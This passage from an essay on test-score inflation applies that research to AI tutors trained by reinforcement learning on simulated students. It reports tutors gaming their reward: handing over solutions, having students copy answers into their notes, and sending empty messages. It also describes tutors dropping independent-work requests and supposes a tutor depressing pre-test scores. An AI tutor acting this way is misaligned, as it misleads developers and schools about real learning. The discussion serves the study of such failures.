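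The gap between black and white students shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have done the most test preparation. If so, score inflation was greatest among the students the policy was most meant to help.

The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But the correlation between the state mathematics test and the other mathematics test was 0.02, so the state test was apparently useless for telling which of these schools were better at mathematics. With only 20 schools, which the researchers hadn't chosen to represent the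 state, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.46, which would still be low for two tests of the same subject.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) examined the Texas questions one by one to find out why scores on the two tests diverged. Differences in the skills and formats the tests covered explained the fourth-graders' extra gains on the state test, but not the eighth-graders', which remain unexplained.

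Jacob had earlier studied Chicago in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). After the district attached consequences to its test in the 1990s, math scores on it rose sharply, but younger students did no better on a state test without such consequences. Teachers also placed more students in special education, held more students back before the tested grades, and spent less time on science and social studies. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a worker rewarded for only some of her tasks.

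### Fifty states since 2009

These are mostly cases that researchers chose because the gains looked suspicious. *Two Watches* (2026), by reardon, Ho and Min, is much broader. It compares two-year changes on states' own tests with the matching changes on NAEP, using 628 pairs from between 2009 and 2024 and leaving out the pandemic. On average, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by 0.045 SD every two years. Since 2015, the gap has been 0.049 SD, with state scores rising by 0.041 SD and NAEP scores falling by 0.008 SD.

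The gap is roughly half the 0.08 SD that earlier researchers found, including Jacob, who examined four states in the 1990s. Nobody has established why it shrank.

Do states that improve on their own tests also tend to improve on NAEP? The abstract gives a correlation of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, but the introduction gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The difference comes from how much error one assumes there is in the state trends. Let N be a state's true change on NAEP and S its true change on its own test. The correlation between them is

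$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(N,S)}{\sqrt{V(N)\,V(S)}}$$

where V is again a variance and cov a covariance. The more of the variation in state trends one puts down to error, the smaller V(S) becomes and the larger r gets. The figures of 0.47 and 0.61 allow for the limited number of students tested and for having to reconstruct each state's average from counts of students at each proficiency level. They assume that nothing else went wrong.

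Two other things probably lowered the correlation. One year's scale may not line up exactly with the next year's, which is called linking error, and the scores are coarse, which distorts the counts at each level. The states' technical reports don't estimate linking error, so reardon and colleagues borrowed an estimate from a study of a single state test. That estimate suggests linking error adds a variance of 0.002 to 0.004 to each two-year change. Correcting for it raises the correlation since 2015 from 0.61 to between 0.70 and 0.87. The range of 0.6 to 0.9 therefore covers everything from no linking error to the largest plausible amount, and it applies only to the years since 2015. Correcting for the largest amount would raise the correlation for the longer period from 0.47 to about 0.67.

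Which correlation is right matters less to someone who has to act on the scores, because the expected NAEP gain is about the same under any of these assumptions. When a state's scores on its own test rise by 0.10 SD more than the average state's, its expected NAEP gain is only about 0.02 SD above average. If there is more error, the true trends agree better, but the measured state trend is a worse guide to the true one, and the two effects cancel. The other 0.08 SD need not all be inflation, since some of it may be real learning of material that the state teaches but NAEP doesn't cover. reardon and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any particular cause.

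An inflated measure can still be useful to someone who knows how much to discount it. The raw trend in state test scores estimates a state's true progress on NAEP since 2015 with a typical error of 0.087 SD. Discounting reduces the error to 0.025 SD. The published NAEP trend has a larger error, 0.046 SD, because NAEP tests so few students. But assuming that every state made average progress would give an error of about 0.032 SD, so the state tests add only a little.

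### Phelps's objection

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, disagrees with this research about why scores inflate. He thinks they inflate when test security is lax, whether or not anything depends on them. He also thinks low-stakes tests are poor audits, because students who have nothing to gain don't try.

His main evidence is a scandal from the 1980s. John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, discovered that every state using nationally normed tests reported scores above the national average. Teachers could often look at these tests beforehand, and many schools used the same questions year after year. Yet with one exception the tests had no official consequences for students, teachers or schools. Admission tests such as the SAT and licensing exams do have serious consequences, but they have tight security too, and Phelps says that they show no inflation. (He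 points out that SAT scores even fell for a time, though falling scores can be inflated as well.)

The complaint that students don't try hard on NAEP is easier to answer. Klein and colleagues point out that if students never try hard, their scores will be too low every year, but the trend will be unaffected. Effort could explain the results since 2009 only if it kept falling, by enough to lower scores by about 0.27 SD over the six two-year periods in the data. That's possible, but it's a much stronger claim than saying that teenagers don't care about NAEP.

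Koretz and colleagues also tested for low effort directly. A few weeks after the district gave Test B, the researchers gave about 135 students a different version of it with nothing at stake. The median scores were within two percentile points of the district's results. Having just taken a similar test may have raised students' scores a little, which could hide some of the effect of low effort, but probably not a 15-point drop.

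The same check counts against the security explanation. If teachers had leaked the questions on Test B or corrected students' answers, scores should have fallen on a version with new questions. Scores didn't fall on that version, but they fell a long way on Test C and on the test with the same content in other formats. This suggests that the district's teachers had prepared students for the kind of questions on Test B, not the particular questions. The sample was small, but I think this is the best single piece of evidence against Phelps.

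Phelps's own statistics give little support to his security explanation either. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) reports a regression on the 20 states with enough of Cannell's data. Tighter security went with very slightly more inflation, which could easily be chance (P = 0.61), while states with high-stakes tests had less inflation (P = 0.09). Phelps concedes that this is a poor test of the security explanation, because states running several tests could choose which one's security to describe to Cannell. It is also a poor test of the pressure explanation, because the inflated scores mostly came from tests other than the high-stakes ones. He also measured inflation by subtracting states' results on NAEP, which is itself a low-stakes test.

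He has a stronger point about coaching. In a meta-analysis he cites, coaching for the SAT raised scores by only 0.09 SD on the verbal section and 0.16 SD on the mathematics section. He calls this "virtually nothing", but it's a lot by the standards of AI tutoring. The mathematics figure is about as large as the whole effect of the adaptive sequence in Taipei, and twice the second-year effect of Khan Academy in Tennessee. Some of the coaching may have taught real mathematics, but a tutor that only coached could look as good as the best-tested tutors available.

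Parts of the objection still hold. Nobody can check the content of the tests in the anonymous district, and the researchers never specified what consequences its scores had. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own students, so cheating could explain some of the eighth-graders' gains that Jacob couldn't account for. Cannell's scandal also suggests that scores can be inflated without official consequences, because administrators who only wanted a good press release had enough reason to tolerate it. A vendor that advertises its learning gains has a similar motive, even if no contract depends on them. Phelps's remedy, having outsiders hold and administer the test, would be sensible for AI tutors whichever explanation is right.

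### Inflation without pressure

Developers can overstate a programme's effect without being under any pressure, just by writing the test themselves. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, compared 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. The inflation varies between developers and is larger for those who teach exactly what is on their test, so it can change how tutors rank, and buyers can't correct for it by halving every figure. Comparing a result from a developer's test with one from an independent test can also be misleading. A tutor that produces a gain of 0.40 SD on its developer's test is probably worse than one that produces 0.25 SD on an independent test.

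Programme size also matters. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024), Kraft, Schueler and Falken pooled 265 randomized trials of tutoring, mostly by people. In large American programmes evaluated with standardized tests, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full set of trials. Most of this drop came from the size of the programmes rather than the choice of test. Software removes the need to find enough good tutors, but the Tennessee trial suggests that getting students to use it is still a problem. A small trial that uses the developer's own test can therefore mislead a school district through both its size and its choice of test.

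### What each side gains

The audits support the first of Campbell's two laws, that a number becomes less accurate once people are under pressure to raise it. They also show that scores were exaggerated more at some schools than at others, which is a bigger problem for choosing between tutors than a large but constant exaggeration would be. In the anonymous district, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the audit test than on the district's own, and one scored more than three years lower, while five scored slightly higher. Some of the schools with the best results on Test B had among the most inflated scores, so rewarding schools for those results would have rewarded inflation.

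Campbell's second law, that the activity itself gets worse, has less support here. Texas students made at least as much progress on NAEP as students elsewhere, and more in fourth-grade mathematics. People who favour optimizing on gains can fairly argue that pressure to raise reading and mathematics scores didn't stop students from learning those subjects. That argument doesn't extend to science and social studies, which Chicago's teachers cut back and these audits didn't cover.

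Defenders can also point out that a randomized trial removes some kinds of inflation. If every school in a state drills its students for the state test, scores rise in both the tutored group and the control group, and the difference between them is unaffected. Only inflation caused by the tutor itself remains. That is probably very small when a company chooses between two wordings of a hint, but it could be large when the company trains a tutor by reinforcement learning. In the state data, an extra 0.10 SD on the pressured test went with an extra 0.02 SD on the audit. The share of a gain that also appears on an audit may be larger than that for the choice between hints and smaller for reinforcement learning.

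## What tutors learn when the reward is a simulated student's gain

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a test score than any school district has. In a typical training run by Macina and colleagues, the tutor held 25,600 conversations, and its simulated students made about 410,000 attempts at test problems, all within ten to twelve hours. Experiments like this show how a tutor behaves when it is trained to raise simulated students' test scores, but not whether a child would learn from it.

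### One training episode

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained one small language model to tutor another in mathematics. They used 10,000 problems from an existing collection, all of which the student model solves on its own between 1% and 60% of the time. Each training episode covers one problem. Either the student offers a solution, which may be wrong, or the tutor asks for one, and the two models then exchange up to 16 messages.

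Afterwards the student attempts the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in view. A third language model acts as a judge. It reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its help was suitable. The reward is

$$r = p - \lambda(1 - a)$$

where p is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct, a is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation on every check and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

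The tutor holds eight separate conversations about each problem. Suppose the student then solves the problem 75% of the time after four of them and 25% of the time after the other four, and the judge accepts all eight. The average reward is 0.5. Training then makes the tutor slightly more likely to use the words from the four better conversations and slightly less likely to use the words from the other four. It leaves the student model unchanged. Every sentence in a conversation gets the same credit, so training reinforces even a useless remark if the conversation earned an above-average reward.

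Leaving the student's first score out of the formula doesn't affect training. All eight conversations concern the same problem, so subtracting the same first score from each reward wouldn't change the differences between the rewards.

### When telling the answer pays

A student that can still see the conversation can copy the answer from it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions of the tutor with different penalties and tried them on 500 new problems:

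| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Solution handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the student's improvement, but it also tripled how often tutors gave away solutions. A developer who tracked only the improvement would have considered the training a success. Tutors trained with little or no penalty stated solutions outright or broke them into fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to.

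The penalty has to be larger than the reward the tutor gains by telling the student the answer. Suppose a student who has seen the answer solves the problem 95% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, telling scores 0.45, which is less than the score for teaching that gets the student to 50% but more than the score for teaching that gets her only to 40%. Telling therefore still scores higher on the hardest problems, where a student most needs to be taught. A penalty of 1 or more should remove the incentive, because a rejected conversation then scores at most zero and an accepted one at least zero. Yet tutors trained with penalties that large still handed over 5% to 18% of solutions. One possible reason is that they learned kinds of handover that their training judge accepted but the different judge used for the final count did not.

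Macina and colleagues later tested a tutor trained by this method more strictly, giving the simulated student a new problem and hiding the tutor's messages. The student's normalized gain was 0.13 with the trained tutor and 0.14 with the same model before any tutor training. The improvement disappeared on this stricter test, much as American schools' gains shrank on audit tests.

Rewarding a tutor for speed strengthens its incentive to give away the answer, since that is usually the quickest route to a solution. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) gave their tutor one point if a simulated student solved the problem within 20 turns, took one away if the student failed, and made the points shrink with every turn. If the points shrink by 10% a turn, a solution is worth 0.73 on turn three and 0.35 on turn ten.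 Nam and colleagues limited this risk by letting the trained part of the system choose only among four broad moves (instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question), while an ordinary language model wrote the words.

### Rewarding the next correct answer

Instead of waiting for the end of the conversation, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each of the tutor's replies separately. The score was

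$$s = 0.5\,y + 0.5\,q$$

where y is the predicted probability that the student's next response will be correct, and q is GPT-4o's rating of the reply against a teaching checklist, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They collected several possible replies at each point in a conversation and trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This tells the training procedure exactly which sentence to encourage, but it looks only one step ahead.

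The predicted chance of a correct student response rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors, mainly because the trained tutor asked easier and more concrete questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract their cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to redo the total. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies got 10 out of 10 on the checklist, but the predicted chance of a correct response was 59% after the first and 84% after the second, so their overall scores were about 0.80 and 0.92.

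The trained tutor's question may well be better, since GPT-4o had just done half the problem for the student. But a student can say "25" without understanding why the cost matters, and the reward counts a correct answer to an easy question as much as one to a hard question. Only the checklist keeps the questions from becoming trivial. When Scarlatos and colleagues gave the prediction more weight, checklist scores generally fell.

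Nobody has shown that the predictor is accurate for children. GPT-3.5 played the students in the dialogues used to test it. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct response. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies first, but their rankings agreed little more than they would by chance (a correlation of 0.06).

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

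Macina and colleagues changed the test so that a tutor could no longer raise the score by telling the student the answer. The simulated student attempts one problem 16 times, discusses a different but similar problem with the tutor, and then attempts the first problem another 16 times. For the second set of attempts, the test replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student can use only what it wrote itself.

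Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the matching problems by changing the numbers or the story, and the researchers kept a new version only if the model got the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch. The new problem can be very close to the original. One pair asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and of 34,034. The answers differ (53 and 50), but 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and 34,034 is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student whose notes contain the first factorization already has four of the five prime factors of the second number.

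The tutor must also meet two pass-or-fail conditions: everything it says must be correct, and it must not hand over the solution. A judge model votes three times on each condition. The tutor has handed over the solution if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do, even if it phrases the hint as a question.

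The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} g\,d & \text{if both conditions hold and } g > 0 \\ g & \text{if both conditions hold and } g \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either condition fails} \end{cases}$$

Here g is the normalized gain, except that when the score falls, g is the plain difference, and d is a discount for length. If the student's solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.55, the gain is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. If the tutor stays within its length limits, which allow about a hundred words of visible text per message, the reward is also 0.40. If every message is 50% over the limit, d is 0.8 and the reward falls to 0.32. If the tutor gives the solution away, the reward is −0.2 however well the student does.

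The two conditions don't need careful balancing, unlike the adjustable penalty in the earlier experiment. Macina and colleagues used the same settings for four tutors of very different sizes.

### The same gain with or without handover

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor with one part missing at a time:

| Version | Normalized gain | Solution handover | Rated better than a human teacher's reply |
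|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The 13% is unreliable because that version often ran out of space while reasoning and sent the student a blank message, which can't reveal anything. More than a quarter of its messages were blank.

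The gain barely changes from row to row, but the handover rate doubles between the first row and the second. A school that compared the first two tutors by learning gains would see no meaningful difference. Testing more students wouldn't help, because the problem isn't mainly noise.

When the student can't see the tutor's messages during the test, handing over the solution no longer earns the tutor extra reward, but it doesn't reduce the reward either, so training doesn't discourage it. This is because the student can copy the solution into its own messages, which stay visible, and because much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, whatever the tutor does. An untrained model that handed over 93% of solutions still produced a gain of 0.14.

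Giving students the answer isn't always bad teaching. In the experiment with American college students described earlier, those who saw the answer and an explanation right after an attempt learned more than those who got hints. The simulated student may have learned as much from a worked solution as from a good question. If so, the measured gain was accurate for this student, and the developers' worry is that children would learn less from being told. That worry is reasonable, but an experiment on a simulated student can't test it.

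The conditions also reduced handover but did not eliminate it. After training, the rate was 31% for the smallest tutor and 9% for the largest, which was also at 9% before training. All the students were simulated, and the table compares only one training run per version, with one random seed and one model size. It therefore shows what probably changes when a part is missing, but not how reliably.

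### Independent work disappears

The largest tutor changed its teaching in ways that many teachers would welcome. Requests for the student to justify something rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, and explanations fell from 19% to 4%. In one conversation about two number sequences, the untrained model explained why only one was arithmetic and told the student which box to tick, while the trained tutor asked what the key difference between the sequences was.

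People who favour optimizing on gains can point out that asking for justification was not part of the reward. But the tutor's instructions came close to suggesting it, since they included the claim that students remember what they work out and put into their own words far better than what they are told. Instructions alone can also have a large effect. When Macina and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the criteria of an independent tutoring benchmark, it scored 0.92 for rigour and 0.97 for avoiding excessive help. Their own tutor, given the same criteria, scored 0.67 and 0.86.

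After training, the tutor's requests for independent work fell to 0% of its moves. Such requests are a valuable part of support fading, in which a tutor gradually withdraws help until the student no longer needs it. A student who tries the next three problems alone may get two wrong today and be much better at such problems next week. But each training conversation covers one problem and ends with a test, so the time and the mistakes count against the tutor, and the benefit comes after the test. Once the tutor has stopped making these requests, further training is unlikely to bring them back, because the procedure can reinforce only things that the tutor sometimes does.

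After training, the tutor also ended fewer conversations itself (53%, down from 82%), and the rest ran until they reached the limit on turns. The length discount applies to each message separately, so it doesn't penalize the tutor for sending additional short messages.

As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, the tutor dropped the task that the reward left out. Schools care a great deal about that task, because a child who can solve fractions only when a tutor asks the next question hasn't finished learning them. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because the test is given too early to detect the loss.

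### How far simulated students resemble real ones

A language model that can solve a problem has trouble behaving like a child who can't. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured the problem using conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a mathematics platform. They had various models generate the student's next message and compared it with the student's actual message.

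One of the models was GPT-4.1, with nearly the same instructions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had given their simulated student. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2% of the time. More elaborate instructions raised this to 3% at most, unless they included a summary of what the student was about to do. Models trained on real conversations matched 5% to 8% of the mistakes. Real students are too unpredictable for any simulator to score near 100%, and a realistic mix of mistakes matters more for training a tutor than matching a particular child's. But the prompted models got the mix wrong too, giving far too many correct answers.

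Macina and colleagues avoided this kind of acting. Their student is a fairly weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) that tries to solve the problems, so its mistakes are real, though they are still a language model's mistakes. The model itself never changes. Everything it has "learned" is text in the conversation, and without that text it is exactly as good at mathematics as before. A student like this can't forget overnight or lose interest, and it doesn't answer a question about fractions by asking for a joke, as some of Khanmigo's users did in Tennessee.

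The most ambitious attempt to build better simulated students is *StudentSim* (2026). For each of 60 people learning chess, English or mathematics, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model first on the records of many students and then on that person's own. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for a program built to imitate human play. In mathematics, where the simulators predicted which of four options a student had chosen, their advantage over GPT-5.4 was small, 64% to 61%.

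Yang and colleagues also measured how well the simulators responded to teaching. After reading a tutor's guidance, the simulated mathematics students corrected a wrong answer 92% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 71% of the time. But this score depends only on whether the simulator's new answer is correct, not on what the real student would have done next. A simulator that understood every explanation immediately would get full marks, even though few real students learn that way.

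They then used their new simulator to train a chess tutor, and competitive players rated its advice. The players found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of its replies, compared with 75.7% before this training. When GPT-5.4 played the student in training instead, the figure was 71.6%, a drop of only three ratings out of 74 from the tutor before training. The better simulated student may not explain most of the gain in accuracy, because the reward based on the new simulator also included a penalty for misdescribing the board. No one tested whether the advice made people better at chess.

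Adak and colleagues argue that a simulated student has to be valid for its intended use. One that is good enough for ranking problems by difficulty may be useless for judging a tutor that teaches through questions. They list five hazards, including fake confusion, unrealistic learning and a judge that shares the simulator's biases, and observe that each makes the tutor look better than it is. For training, the simulated student most needs to respond to different kinds of teaching as a real one would. A developer could check this by testing two tutors with both real and simulated students and seeing whether the same tutor produces larger gains in both groups. None of the projects described here did so. The preferred prompt for the Dutch tutor changed after feedback from real students, which suggests that the two groups would sometimes gain more from different tutors.

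### Raising the score without more learning

Researchers have seen tutors raise a simulated student's score in several ways that involve little or no teaching. The simplest is to state the answer when the test repeats the same problem. While developing their design, Macina and colleagues also saw tutors tell the student the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which turned the tutor's words into the student's own notes. Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for the gain the student made unaided. The researchers looked for such behaviour by reading conversations and having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. They also had the judge reject any conversation in which the tutor dictated what the student should say.

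A tutor used by children could do the equivalent of each. It could have a child copy a worked example into notes she is allowed to keep during the test, or it could get credit for what her teacher taught her between the two tests. It is not known whether a tutor trained on children's scores would learn to do either.

A tutor could also raise its measured gain by lowering the student's first test score. Suppose a child can solve half the problems before the lesson and 60% after it. Her normalized gain is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. If confusing instructions lower her first score to 40%, the gain becomes 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, and the tutor appears two thirds more effective without teaching her anything more. Macina and colleagues' tutor couldn't do this, because they measured and stored the first score before the conversation began. A commercial tutor could, if it gave the first test itself and its developers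 trained it on the difference between the scores. Training would then reinforce a discouraging introduction even if the tutor intended no harm.

A chatbot tutor could raise measured gains in several other ways that are equally untested. It could encourage children to try hard on the second test but not on the first, or drive weaker students to quit. It could also drill the test's question formats, as some schools have, and a test that changes only the numbers probably wouldn't reveal this. There are no reports of chatbots learning these tricks from children, but no trials have trained them on children's scores, so there has been little chance to see it happen.

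## Does an early test pick the teaching that lasts?

A tutor that uses no tricks can still be the wrong choice if the gains it produces fade faster than another tutor's. Most educational gains shrink after the teaching stops, but this matters for choosing between tutors only if it changes which one ranks higher.

If all tutors' effects fade at the same rate, the order stays the same. But tutor B, which is behind tutor A at the end of instruction, overtakes it when

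$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} > \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

where e is a tutor's effect at the end of instruction and p is the share of it that lasts. If A raises scores by 0.40 SD and B by 0.25 SD, A's early effect is 1.6 times B's, so B has to keep more than 1.6 times as large a share. With 60% against A's 25%, for example, B ends up ahead by 0.15 to 0.10. If the early effects were 0.22 and 0.20 SD, B could overtake A by keeping 45% against A's 40%. Large early leads are therefore fairly safe and small ones aren't. This is awkward for optimization, because the versions of a tutor that a company tests against one another usually differ by very little.

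A district whose contract pays for each point of gain overpays for learning that doesn't last, even if every tutor's effect fades at the same rate.

### Rereading and recall

The teaching method that produces higher scores on an early test can produce lower scores on a test days later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 undergraduates read two short passages, then spent seven minutes rereading one and seven minutes writing down what they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later remembered 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of the ideas in the passage they had practised recalling. For students tested after two days, the figures were 54% and 68%, and for those tested after a week, they were 42% and 56%.

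In a second experiment, 180 students each worked on one passage for four periods and took the final test either five minutes or a week later:

| How students spent the four periods | Remembered after 5 minutes | Remembered after a week | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 83% | 40% | 48% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 78% | 56% | 72% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 71% | 61% | 86% |

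If someone who had never seen the passage would remember nothing, the last column gives the p in the formula above. Reading four times had 1.17 times the early effect of reading once and recalling three times, but the second method kept 1.8 times as large a share of its effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period five. But the first experiment gave both activities the same time, and there too the method that led early fell behind later.

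The students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, compared with three or four times for those who mostly recalled it, and were the most confident that they would remember it in a week. A developer who chose between these methods using student ratings or a test at the end of the session would have picked the one that did worst a week later.

These students had to remember a text, not solve problems, and nobody corrected their mistakes. An AI tutor can correct a student after every attempt, which might remove the early disadvantage of recall. The experiment also doesn't show that tutors should hide answers. The American college students who did best when they saw the answer straight away had first attempted the task themselves, so they too had practised recalling.

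*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses such experiments to distinguish performance from learning, which people can confuse when they look at a single score. *Performance* is what one can observe during instruction or immediately afterwards, including temporary ups and downs. *Learning* is the relatively permanent change that lets someone remember something later and use it in a new situation. By these definitions, a post-test in the same session measures performance, and researchers have to infer learning from it.

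An early test can also show a tie between two teaching methods when students will remember more from one of them. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, high-school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same on a test right after their last session, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. A company that compared tutors with these two schedules using only the first test would have found almost no difference, and might well have kept the more convenient one.

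Ties are especially likely when students get everything right. In a 1929 experiment, one group studied a list of words until they could recall all of it, and another group reached that point and then studied for as long again. The second group remembered more up to four weeks later. A tutor that moves a student on as soon as it estimates she has mastered a skill could therefore produce the same score on an immediate test as one that keeps her practising, in less time. The faster tutor might still be better overall if it used the saved time well, but the immediate test couldn't show that.

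### Practising one kind of problem at a time

The second well-known reversal is directly relevant to tutors that choose a student's next exercise. In a 2007 experiment, Rohrer and Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Some students practised one solid at a time (blocked practice), while others practised the same kinds of problems in a mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems correctly during practice, but a week later it solved only 20% of the test problems, compared with 63% for the mixed group. *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning* puts the difference at 1.34 standard deviations.

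The early measure here was accuracy during practice, not a post-test, though the result is often used as evidence against early tests. A student solving her fourth wedge problem in a row knows which formula to use before she reads the problem, but on a test that covers all four solids, she has to work out which formula applies. The blocked group might have done worse on such a test that same afternoon.

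*What you learn is more than what you see*, a study in middle-school mathematics, supports this reading. It reports that students who had practised mixed problems did better than those who had practised in blocks, both one day and 30 days after a review session, and that the advantage was larger at 30 days. A test the next day would have identified the better method but understated its advantage.

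*Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) found the same pattern in a real course. Samani and Pan changed only the order of the homework problems in two lecture sections with 350 students in total. For four weeks one section had mixed homework and the other had the usual blocks, and then they swapped. Each four-week stage ended with a surprise test of new, harder problems on topics students had last met more than a week before.

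| Stage | Homework score, mixed | Homework score, blocked | Surprise test, mixed | Surprise test, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 69% | 74% | 54% | 43% |
| Weeks 5–8 | 67% | 76% | 47% | 27% |

The advantage switched sections when the homework did, so it can't be explained simply by one section having better students. The analysis left out the roughly one in six students who hadn't done all the homework. It also can't separate the benefit of mixing topics from the benefit of spreading each topic over several assignments. The second limitation matters less to developers than to psychologists, because a tutor could do both.

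Rewarding a problem-choosing tutor for correct answers during practice would strongly favor blocked practice. Scarlatos and colleagues trained their chatbot partly on the predicted chance that the student's next response would be correct, which similarly favors keeping the next step easy. Practice scores were also misleading in the Turkish trial, where students scored higher with GPT Base than with the textbook.

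But developers can't assume that harder practice is always better. *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule* describes an experiment with beginners learning to read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). On the delayed test, those who had practised in blocks got 34% right and those with mixed practice got 24%. Mixing may help only once students know enough to compare the types, though the experiment's 51 students are too few to establish that. *What you learn is more than what you see* mentions laboratory work in which the better order depended on the kind of categories people were learning, and a delay before the test made no difference.

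### Effects a year later

Longer-term evidence comes from randomized trials in which researchers retested children well after a programme had ended. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects*, published in Psychological Science in the Public Interest, summarizes a 2020 review that found no meta-analysis in which effects lasted in full.

*How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) analysed 87 comparisons between a programme and a control group, taken from 69 studies. The programmes lasted a little over seven months on average and included preschools, reading lessons and courses meant to keep teenagers off drugs. The average effect was 0.30 SD when the programmes ended, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later, and 0.07 SD after one to two years. The last figure is less reliable, because few researchers followed children for that long and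 those who did had found larger effects when their programmes ended.

Averages like these could hide any number of changes in the order. So Watts and colleagues matched each effect at the end of a programme with the effect on the same measure six to twelve months later, and fitted a line:

$$\text{later effect} = 0.06 + 0.46 \times \text{effect at the end}$$

The slope of this line, 0.46, is the *persistence rate*. It is the right number for comparing two programmes because the intercept, 0.06, applies to both and cancels out. If one programme leads another by 0.10 SD at the end, its expected lead six to twelve months later is 0.046 SD. The intercept makes small effects look more durable than large ones. On this line, an effect of 0.15 SD is expected to shrink to 0.13 SD, and one of 0.30 SD to 0.20 SD.

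These results give considerable support to optimizing on measured gains. Programmes with bigger effects at the end tended to have bigger effects later, and almost none of the twelve other features that Watts and colleagues tested, including the children's age, the programme's length and whether it involved parents, improved the prediction. Persistence rates appeared to be higher for older children than for preschoolers (0.56 against 0.33) and for narrow programmes than for broad ones (0.49 against 0.15), but with twelve features tested, one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and the age difference was reversed at one to two years.

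*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compared how long gains in the two kinds of skill lasted, using 86 trials with 56,662 participants. Effects of the same initial size faded at about the same rate over six to twelve months, and after one to two years the effects on academic and other cognitive skills had, if anything, lasted better. These results contradict critics who sometimes suggest that the problem is testing academic skills, and that gains in patience or self-control would last better. The trials come from the same collection that Watts and colleagues used, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other.

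### How often the order changes

The slope of 0.46 is an average, and slopes varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Adding all the programme features to the analysis reduced that standard deviation only to 0.18. So some programmes' effects last much better than others', and these features only partly predict which ones.

The averages for different groups of programmes show what this does to rankings. Watts and colleagues split their programmes in two in twelve different ways, once for each feature. In nine of the splits, the half with the larger average effect at the end was still ahead six to twelve months later. In the other three, the order changed:

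| Programmes compared | Effects at the end (SD) | Effects 6–12 months later (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Added school time, or didn't | 0.41 and 0.29 | 0.13 and 0.22 |
| Broad aims, or narrow | 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.10 and 0.23 |
| Began by 2000, or later | 0.40 and 0.23 | 0.21 and 0.22 |

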